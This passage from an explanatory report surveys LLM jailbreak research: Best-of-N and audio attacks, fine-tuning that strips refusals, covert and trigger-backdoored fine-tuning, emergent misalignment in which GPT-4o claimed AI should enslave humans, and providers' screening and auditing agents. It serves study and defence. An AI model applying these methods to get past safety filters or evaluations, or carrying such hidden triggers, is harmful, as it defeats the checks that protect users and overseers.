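Four months later, outside researchers measured how far this weakness went. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a group that included Anthropic staff, sent the same request over and over with random changes until one version worked. For typed text they scrambled letters and capitals, for pictures they varied the appearance of the written words, and for speech they altered the recording and added background sound. They used 159 harmful requests, and a person checked every reply that the automated judge marked as a success. Partial answers counted. These are the success rates, in percent:

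| Model | Typed, up to 10,000 tries | Pictured, up to 7,200 tries | Spoken, up to 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | no speech input |

Images were harder to exploit than typed text on every model tested. The smaller number of tries doesn't explain this, since the success rate for typed text on GPT-4o was still 87% at 7,200 tries. Speech was harder to exploit than text on GPT-4o but about ten percentage points easier on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini results measure only the model's own refusals, because Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter, as an attacker could also do. The GPT-4o speech test used the Realtime API, which powers ChatGPT's newer voice mode. OpenAI's description of its speech checks focuses on ChatGPT itself, so the success rate in the app could be lower.

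The rates depend heavily on persistence. A single typed request with no changes succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tries, *N*, roughly according to a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

The constant *a* sets how hard the model is to break at the start, and *b* sets how quickly more tries help. With invented values of $a=3$ and $b=0.3$, the success rate would be 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the final rates with an average error of 6.3 percentage points for images and 2.5 for speech. If the curve continued, enough tries would eventually get the model to answer almost any request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law. This disagreement affects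 forecasts for very large numbers of tries, but not the rates Hughes and colleagues observed.

Blocking example prompts would be almost useless against this attack. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so its first success was partly luck, and an attacker can generate endless others. Limiting how many requests an account can send would do more, because the attack needs many tries. Checking the chatbot's replies would also do more.

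### Accents, echoes and the limits of a transcript

In 2025 the question of speech met the language gap described earlier for typed text. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, converted the 520 requests from Zou and colleagues into synthetic speech in six languages and played them to five open models that had refused most harmful speech in an earlier benchmark. The average success rates, in percent, were:

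| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English, typed | 2.4 |
| English, spoken | 2.0 |
| German, typed | 3.9 |
| German, spoken | 12.3 |
| English in voices trained on regional accents | 2.5 |
| English in voices built for another language | 11.4 |
| English, with added reverberation | 17.6 |
| German, with added reverberation | 41.6 |

Attacks in ordinary spoken English worked no better than typed ones, and regional accents made little difference, which fits OpenAI's result for its 27 voices. The large increases came from other languages, voices reading a language they weren't built for, and above all distorted sound. The highest rate of unsafe replies, 61%, came from one model when a Kenyan accent was combined with reverberation. Roh and colleagues suspect that the models had little safety training on audio, and that small errors in processing a spoken request let it get past refusals learned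 from text. A classifier labeled the replies safe or unsafe, so the rates don't measure how useful the answers were.

OpenAI had also flagged echo and noise as problems in GPT-4o, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. It makes checking a transcript of the request less reliable. If distortion changes the transcript, the classifier may receive a harmless or garbled sentence while the model still understands the request. Checking a transcript of the reply avoids this problem, because a harmful answer contains the same words whether or not the request was distorted. OpenAI checks both, but only for certain categories.

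Roh's experiment and the 2024 tests do not show how well today's assistants handle distorted speech. Roh and colleagues did not test any commercial chatbots, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Hughes and colleagues jailbroke.

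## How could a few dollars of fine-tuning remove a model's refusals?

The attacks described so far change what a chatbot reads, sees or hears, but not the model itself. A fine-tuning API lets outsiders alter the model by paying to train it further on their own data, without receiving its weights. OpenAI began offering one for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Deng and colleagues used it to make ChatGPT refuse harmful requests more often, and Zeng and colleagues used it to build their persuasive rewriting model. About two months after the launch, another group reported using it to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals.

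### What the customer controls

The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a system prompt, a user's message and the reply the model should learn. The company trains a copy of its model on the file, inside its own systems, and gives the customer access to the result. In 2023 OpenAI let customers adjust only one setting, the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data.

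Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the goal of this training as:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p\big(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the company's model and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. The file holds *m* examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a target reply $a_i$. The sum falls as the target replies become more likely. The suffix search by Zou and colleagues used the same kind of loss, but changed the input instead of the weights.

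Fine-tuning trains the model only on the customer's examples, so nothing in the process preserves its refusals. It doesn't change the safety classifiers, but it does change the same weights that refusal training shaped. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, call fine-tuning access "gray-box" because the customer can't see the weights but can do more than send messages.

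### Harmful, obedient and ordinary training data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B on their own computers. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeated tries did not inflate the rates.

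The researchers used three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second looked harmless but taught the model to put obedience first. The third came from public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. These are the harmfulness rates, in percent, before and after training:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
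| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 87.0 | 0.3 → 80.3 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 obedience examples, 10 epochs | 0.0 → 87.3 | 0.0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | not tested | 0.0 → 18.8 |

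The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its number of harmful answers to the test requests from about six to about 293. For Llama 2, training on the ten examples took only five updates of the weights. The models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general, rather than memorising particular answers, because the training examples did not overlap with the test requests.

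The obedience examples contained no toxic or sensitive words, and GPT-4 did not flag any of them as harmful. They needed more training to work on GPT-3.5, where the harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The original model refused every test request, even though the requests used the same obedient framing as the training data, so the training caused the harmful responses.

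An honest customer could weaken a model's refusals without noticing by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. The paper's example is a company that fine-tunes a model as a school tutor. After this kind of training, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Training Llama 2 in larger or noisier steps generally weakened its refusals further. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against refusing, a conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

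Adding refusals to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten safety examples to the obedience data cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca, the lowest rate was 19.7%, well above the starting rate of 5.5%.

Testing the finished model can also miss the problem. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared in the request. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it, so a company that tested it only with ordinary harmful requests could have approved it.

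Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and wrote that the disclosure and continuing discussions might lead to mitigations. As far as they knew, none of their attacks had triggered the moderation that OpenAI already applied to customers' training files.

### The same attack on GPT-4

OpenAI did not open GPT-4 fine-tuning to every customer. According to Klu (2025), a software vendor, it planned an experimental programme and would invite developers who already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to apply. Some outsiders got early access to look for weaknesses. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) worked with OpenAI to test the service for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to do refusal training.

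Researchers from the University of Illinois and Stanford started with requests that broke OpenAI's usage policies. They collected answers from an open model without refusals, discarded the harmless ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the remaining 340 pairs of requests and answers. On 59 held-out requests, the success rate rose from 6.8% (four requests) to 94.9% (56 requests). Three of the four requests that succeeded before fine-tuning, including one for an article promoting gambling, arguably didn't break OpenAI's rules. The researchers judged the replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and counted an answer as a success even if it also discouraged the user.

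Fine-tuning on about 30 examples was nearly enough to remove GPT-4's refusals. The model answered almost every test request, though more of its answers were only partly harmful than with a larger training set. The 59 test requests came from the same sources as the training data, which probably made the model more likely to answer them. On 16 harder requests from outside those sources, the fine-tuned model answered ten directly and the other six after a short preparatory conversation. The original GPT-4 still refused those six after the same preparation.

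Translation attacks often produced vague answers, but fine-tuning left GPT-4 nearly as capable as before. On a broad exam benchmark, GPT-4 scored 82.0% before Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it and 81.3% after, and it lost at most three percentage points on the other four tests. The training answers came from a weaker model, so GPT-4 didn't need to learn dangerous facts from them and mainly learned to stop refusing.

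The researchers put the full cost at under $245, compared with the $0.20 that Qi's team paid. Most of the money went to people who wrote and sort requests. The researchers estimated that fine-tuning GPT-4 accounted for about $63, but they had to assume a price because OpenAI hadn't yet put the service on general sale.

After the disclosure, OpenAI added mitigations, including a filter for some harmful prompts, that made the attack harder to repeat. But when Zhan and colleagues tried again, their training examples still got through. Because they were working with the company and reran their own method, they had better evidence of its response than most outside researchers get.

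Pelrine and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation FAR AI, tested GPT-4 fine-tuning in the same period, using API credits from OpenAI. They report that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones weakened GPT-4's safeguards. Similarly, Qi's team found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both refused less after training on benign data.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

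Developers train refusals with thousands of examples or more, yet ten can undo most of the work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain this by looking at where in a reply the safety training has its effect. The chance of a complete harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest:

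$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before refusal training a model has a 50% chance of producing the first token of a harmful answer and an 80% chance of completing the answer after that token. It then gives the harmful answer 40% of the time. If refusal training cuts the first chance to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the answer 0.08% of the time and looks safe in almost any test. But once something gets the model past the first token, the chance of the harmful answer is still 80%.

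Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Google's safety-trained Gemma 7B began 96.7% with a single phrase. Researchers then made versions of these models that had never had safety training begin each reply with a refusal phrase. Llama 2's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. An opening refusal alone therefore has much of the effect of safety training.

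The reverse also works. When the researchers started the safety-trained Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. This helps explain why Wei's cheerful opening phrase and Zou's suffixes worked, since both were meant to control how the reply began.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers collect training data. People who write example answers don't naturally start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come after one.

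They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples and tracked how its refusals broke down. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most in the first few tokens of the reply, so refusals that depend on those opening words are easy to remove.

If this account is right, protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning should protect the refusals. The researchers tested that by multiplying the pull of each training token by a weight:

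$$w_t=2\,\sigma\Big(\beta_t\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* of the target reply, each probability takes the earlier text into account, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1, as in ordinary training. It shrinks as the tuned model makes the token more likely than the original model did, and a large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. These were the attack success rates, in percent:

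| Training data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, protected | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma 7B, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Obedience examples | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The protected models still learned most of what honest customers wanted. On summaries, Llama 2 scored 50.1 with protection and 51.7 without. It lost more on arithmetic word problems, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while Gemma lost nothing. The experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation than the measurements are, because the researchers changed only how far training could shift the opening tokens, and the attack mostly failed. A company could use the method in its own service, where it controls the training, but the method wouldn't protect open models, which users can train however they like. All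 the attacks tested are older than the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against data designed to get around it.

Another approach is to train the model beforehand to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using example replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. After this training, attacks that started the model's reply with five harmful tokens worked only 2.8% of the time. The training also cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes on the 330 requests from 36.5% to 18.4%. It gave less protection against fine-tuning, and harmful training data could still make the model comply with harmful requests.

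Developers have had these findings since 2024, but standard methods still seem to work mainly at the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common training method with a staged one. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can still reveal that an answer is harmful well after the answer has begun. The signal is clearest when researchers interrupt the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This suggests that a model can detect harm in its answer and keep writing, and that better training might teach it to stop.

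### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause problems besides the loss of refusals. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the fullest account.

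Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The resulting model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight unrelated open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion to hire a killer, made to someone who was fed up with a husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the eight questions to bring out this behaviour, so the 20% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

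Control models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did those trained to answer harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the users in the training data explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, and those models didn't change either. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the training data seems to imply matters, and not only the code itself.

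The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the loss of opening refusals can't explain their behaviour. The two failures need separate tests, because a company that checks a fine-tuned model only for lost refusals could miss one that volunteers dangerous advice to someone who says they are bored.

OpenAI, which had given the researchers computing credits, published its own investigation of the finding in June 2025 and acknowledged their work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on incorrect advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so refusal training doesn't cause it.

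To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the same feature was most active on role-play jailbreaks. The role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tested may therefore activate a feature that bad training data also strengthens.

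According to OpenAI, further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to zero. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features had weakened in the misaligned models, and that strengthening them could also restore normal behaviour. Preventing the misalignment looks harder, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment.

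It is uncertain how often this happens to real customers, because most of the experiments used training data written by language models. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. OpenAI suggested that its persona features could become an early warning system during training, but it announced no change to the fine-tuning service in either the paper or the accompanying post. Betley and colleagues point out that a company that relies on inspecting customers' data may miss the problem, because the file may contain no example of the behaviour the company wants to catch.

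## What did providers change in their fine-tuning services, and did it hold?

OpenAI was already screening customers' training files when researchers first used fine-tuning to remove GPT-3.5's refusals. When it announced the service in August 2023, in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, it said it would check every file with its Moderation API, a free service for detecting harmful text, and with a second system built on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues cited that announcement in their 2023 paper, so OpenAI can't have introduced the screening in response to their experiments.

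### Stricter screening of training files

The 2023 screening was lax, though OpenAI seems to have had the technical ability to do better. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through several public tools. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, and neither of two rival tools flagged more than 27 of either. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the top score for harmfulness. OpenAI's fine-tuning service still accepted the file, even though one of its two checks ran on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had set the deployed system to flag much less.

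The filter that OpenAI added after Zhan's attack on GPT-4 had let the same training data through, but by 2025 the rules were much tighter. In October of that year, Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, reported that OpenAI rejected a whole job if its filters flagged even one example. This rule blocked their own first attempts. For a file *D* with *m* examples, it amounts to:

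$$\text{accepted}(D)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-s(x_i)\big)$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is 1 if the filter flags example $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so a single flag makes the whole product zero.

Rejecting a file because one example was flagged also affects honest customers. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless example in 1,000 (an invented rate), a harmless file of 1,000 examples would pass only 37% of the time. The provider must make false positives extremely rare or turn away many of its customers.

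In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset as unsafe for two newer models, though the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer said they had also run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether the rejection was a false positive, but it suggests that OpenAI screened data for newer models more strictly, and with something other than its public tool.

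### What happens when a filter misses a quarter of the harmful examples

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, measured how much harmful data good moderation tools let through and how much damage the remainder does. They took 1,500 harmful questions and answers from a public dataset and ran them through five tools:

| Moderation tool | Harmful examples missed, of 1,500 | Share missed |
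|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 392 | 26% |
| WildGuard | 425 | 28% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 640 | 43% |
| ShieldGemma | 729 | 49% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 898 | 60% |

They then fine-tuned five small open models on ordinary tasks, such as summarising chats or turning questions into database queries. They trained each model on the task data alone, on the task data plus the 392 examples that GPT-4o had missed, and on the task data plus all 1,500. The harmful rate is the share of 700 new harmful questions that the finished model answered harmfully, as judged by another model. These are the rates in percent, averaged over the five tasks:

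| Model | Task data only | Plus the 392 missed | Plus all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 11.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3 | 18.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 36.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7 | 39.1 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 48.7 | 55.0 |

Screening protected the Llama models fairly well and Mistral hardly at all. The examples it missed seem to have been milder than those it caught, since on Gemma and Qwen all 392 of them did about as much damage as 100 examples picked at random from the full set. They were still enough to undo much of the refusal training in three of the five models.

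Yang and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained on the rest, which is more lenient than OpenAI's rule. If a filter independently misses each harmful example 26% of the time, and one flag is enough to block a file, then a file with ten harmful examples gets through about once in 700,000 attempts. The rule therefore makes an imperfect filter very effective against a careless attacker, but a careful one would send only examples that the filter was likely to miss.

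Filters have improved too. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 580 openly harmful examples, it missed only 1.2%. Their set was easier than Yang's, though, because they built it from examples that another OpenAI model had already classified as harmful.

### Files with no harmful-looking example

In the 2025 paper *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-Tuning APIs*, Xander Davies and colleagues argued that improving a filter that checks examples one at a time doesn't help if none of them looks harmful. They call such a file "pointwise undetectable". If each example could equally have come from an honest customer, the provider can't reject any of them without also rejecting honest files, however capable its filter is. The provider would have to consider the file as a whole, or look at what the training did to the model.

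An attack on GPT-4 had already shown that this was a practical problem. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained the model in a way that neither moderation of the training file nor standard safety tests of the finished model would catch. The group included all three researchers who wrote *Jailbroken*. They worked through OpenAI's programme for outside testers and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing. OpenAI then limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners, and the group wrote that the public therefore couldn't carry out the attack.

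That protection came from the limit on access, and it didn't carry over to later models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) recreated eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Two were versions of Halawi's attack aimed at GPT-4.1, and another was the obedience data that Qi's team had used on GPT-3.5 in 2023. All eight got past OpenAI's checks, and each fine-tuned model gave harmful answers when the researchers prompted it as the attack required.

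This retest is unusually good because it repeated old methods on OpenAI's live service after the company had tightened its rules. Two years after the earliest attack, the service still accepted similar data for the model that attack first targeted. OpenAI had made openly harmful files much harder to submit, but it had no general fix for files that only look harmless.

### Testing the finished model

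A provider can also test a model after fine-tuning. Qi's team suggested this in 2023, and OpenAI was doing it by September 2025. According to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI assesses each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the customer from deploying the model and reports which categories failed. Honest customers can use the report to repair their data, but attackers can also use it to learn what the check caught.

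Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform, screens the training data and tests the finished model before making it available. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, Microsoft stops the job, names the types of harm it found and doesn't charge the customer.

These tests also produce false positives, or at least inconsistent results. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model they were training to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's checks. The customer retrained on an older dataset that had passed, with the same settings, and that model failed too. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

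The main weakness of these tests is that they detect only the behavior their questions bring out, as Qi's secret-trigger version of GPT-3.5 had shown. Several of the models in Egler and colleagues' recreated attacks likewise looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests and became dangerous only when the researchers asked in the particular way each attack had taught.

OpenAI's 13 categories also leave out the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning on insecure code. Egler's team used that data in one of its eight attacks, and all eight got past the checks.

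Yang and colleagues propose repairing a fine-tuned model that fails a test instead of blocking it. Their method compares the model's average internal state on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, then copies back a small share of the original weights to undo the change. Across 125 fine-tuned models, it cut the average harmful rate from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered performance on the customers' tasks by 2.93%. A company that sells fine-tuning has the original weights, so it could do this without knowing the customer's plans for the model. OpenAI's guide mentions only blocking and leaves the repair to the customer.

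### Attacks that still worked in 2025

Three studies from 2025 tested the commercial services with new attacks. Their success rates aren't directly comparable because the requests and judges differed, but in all three studies, attacks got past the screening in place.

Joshua Kazdan and colleagues developed the earliest attack, which used only training examples that looked harmless. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded on 57% of harmful requests to GPT-4o, for about $85 in training costs.

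In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The group came mainly from FAR AI, where Pelrine and colleagues had done their earlier work on GPT-4. Jailbreak-tuning means fine-tuning a model to make it especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. They scored replies to 60 harmful requests on Souly's 0-to-1 measure. The strongest version of the attack scored near the maximum on almost every model, while fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary harmful data scored only about 0.35. The attack cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours per model. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge did about as well afterwards as before.

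The study also found that protections differed widely between companies. OpenAI screened training data, as did Amazon's Bedrock service, through which customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then the strongest Anthropic model open to fine-tuning. Bedrock rejected a dataset of harmless book passages that OpenAI's filters had accepted. Google's Vertex AI, which offered three Gemini models, had no screening.

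This gap let the team measure the effect of screening by comparing, on Vertex AI, openly harmful data with the weaker data that a screened service would let through. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weaker data lowered the harmfulness score by about 50 percentage points. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lowered the score by only 10 to 20 points, because that model was more susceptible to begin with. Screening therefore makes attacks less effective even when it doesn't stop them, but it helps less on a more susceptible model. Murphy and colleagues suggest that providers set the sensitivity of their filters to match each model's susceptibility. They also warn that releasing a model for fine-tuning amounts to releasing its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards.

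Li and colleagues had the highest success rates at the lowest cost. The one-flag rule blocked their first attempts, but they found another way past it. On two test sets, their fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models gave harmful answers to more than 95% of requests. A request counted toward that figure if any of five replies got the top harmfulness score. Without the hidden condition the researchers had trained in, the same models gave such answers to about 2% of requests, so they would probably pass a test with ordinary questions. Each run cost about $6 and took five to ten minutes.

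In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested a new attack against the defense Qi, Panda and colleagues had proposed, which protects the opening words of a reply. A protected Llama 2 7B complied with 3.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, and with 99.1% after fine-tuning on data designed to get around the protection.

Most researchers who published attacks warned OpenAI first, but Li and colleagues wrote that they would share their findings with the company after publication. This left OpenAI no time to prepare a fix beforehand, and it makes any later change harder to trace to a private report. The researchers withheld their harmful examples and the exact trigger, and said they would release their code.

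### Using an AI agent as the auditor

Egler and colleagues recreated the eight attacks to develop a better check. They proposed an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job as a human reviewer might. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and design new tests based on what it found. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

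The team ran 20 audits on each of the eight attacks and on each of five harmless jobs. They compared different sets of tools at the same false-positive rate, the share of harmless audits that scored as attacks. These are the detection rates when that rate was 1%:

| What the agent could do | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
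| Do both, and question the two models freely | 35.6% |
| Do all this, summarise the whole file, write code and tailor the tests to the data | 56.2% |

The top two rows resemble the checks that providers already run, which test the finished model and screen the file. Each alone found less than a quarter of the attacks. The agent did better when it could use clues in the data to decide what to ask the model. It caught every kind of attack at least once, including both versions of Halawi's.

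However, the 56.2% rate comes from only 160 audits of malicious jobs, of which the agent flagged 90, and the 1% false-positive rate represents one of 100 audits of harmless jobs. A nearly identical setup, in which the agent could not run code, detected only 4.2% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, but 59.5% when the researchers allowed a 5% rate. Small differences in how the agent scores a few harmless jobs can therefore change the detection rate substantially.

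A 1% false-positive rate may also be too high for a large service. If one job in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), 100,000 jobs would include 100 attacks. The agent would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest customers. Some of those flags would be useful, since Egler's team found that a few of the supposedly harmless models had become less safe. Cost is less of a problem, since a simple audit cost about $1 and the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average.

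The researchers also tried having one agent review the work of ten others. Given only the training data and the two models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. The researchers concluded that attackers could still often evade the system and that it needed more work before any company could rely on it.

### OpenAI closes the service

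OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which it lists the products it is retiring, gives these dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can no longer create new ones |
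| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | No customer can create new fine-tuned models |

Other fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which may be soon. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported in October that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. That date comes from a small technology site, not from OpenAI's own list, whose entries run to July.

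For an attacker, this is the most complete change any provider has made to fine-tuning, because it removes the service instead of adding another check. There is no evidence that the decision was a response to the researchers who had spent three years breaking the service. Neither the deprecations page nor OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning, which now opens with a notice that the platform is closed to new users, gives a reason. A customer quoted the company's email on its developer forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and the quoted passages don't mention safety either.

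The schedule doesn't suggest an emergency. OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a widely available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Active fine-tuning customers got eight months. New organisations lost access on the day of the announcement, but that would also be the natural way to close a product for commercial reasons.

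Others have offered commercial explanations. The customer who quoted the email wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. In a second thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another guessed that the company was short of computing power. Tessl, a software vendor, suggested on its blog that better general models had reduced the need for fine-tuning, and pointed out that OpenAI had recommended it to businesses as "the tailored option" only a year earlier. These are guesses by outsiders, and a safety explanation would be too.

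OpenAI had also for some time limited fine-tuning by leaving out newer models. Customers in the second thread noted that ordinary fine-tuning covered only versions of GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the variant that trains a model with scores instead of example answers worked only with o4-mini. So none of the 2025 attacks could have reached the GPT-5 series through this service. OpenAI hasn't said whether it left those models out for safety, cost or lack of demand.

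### What customers can still fine-tune

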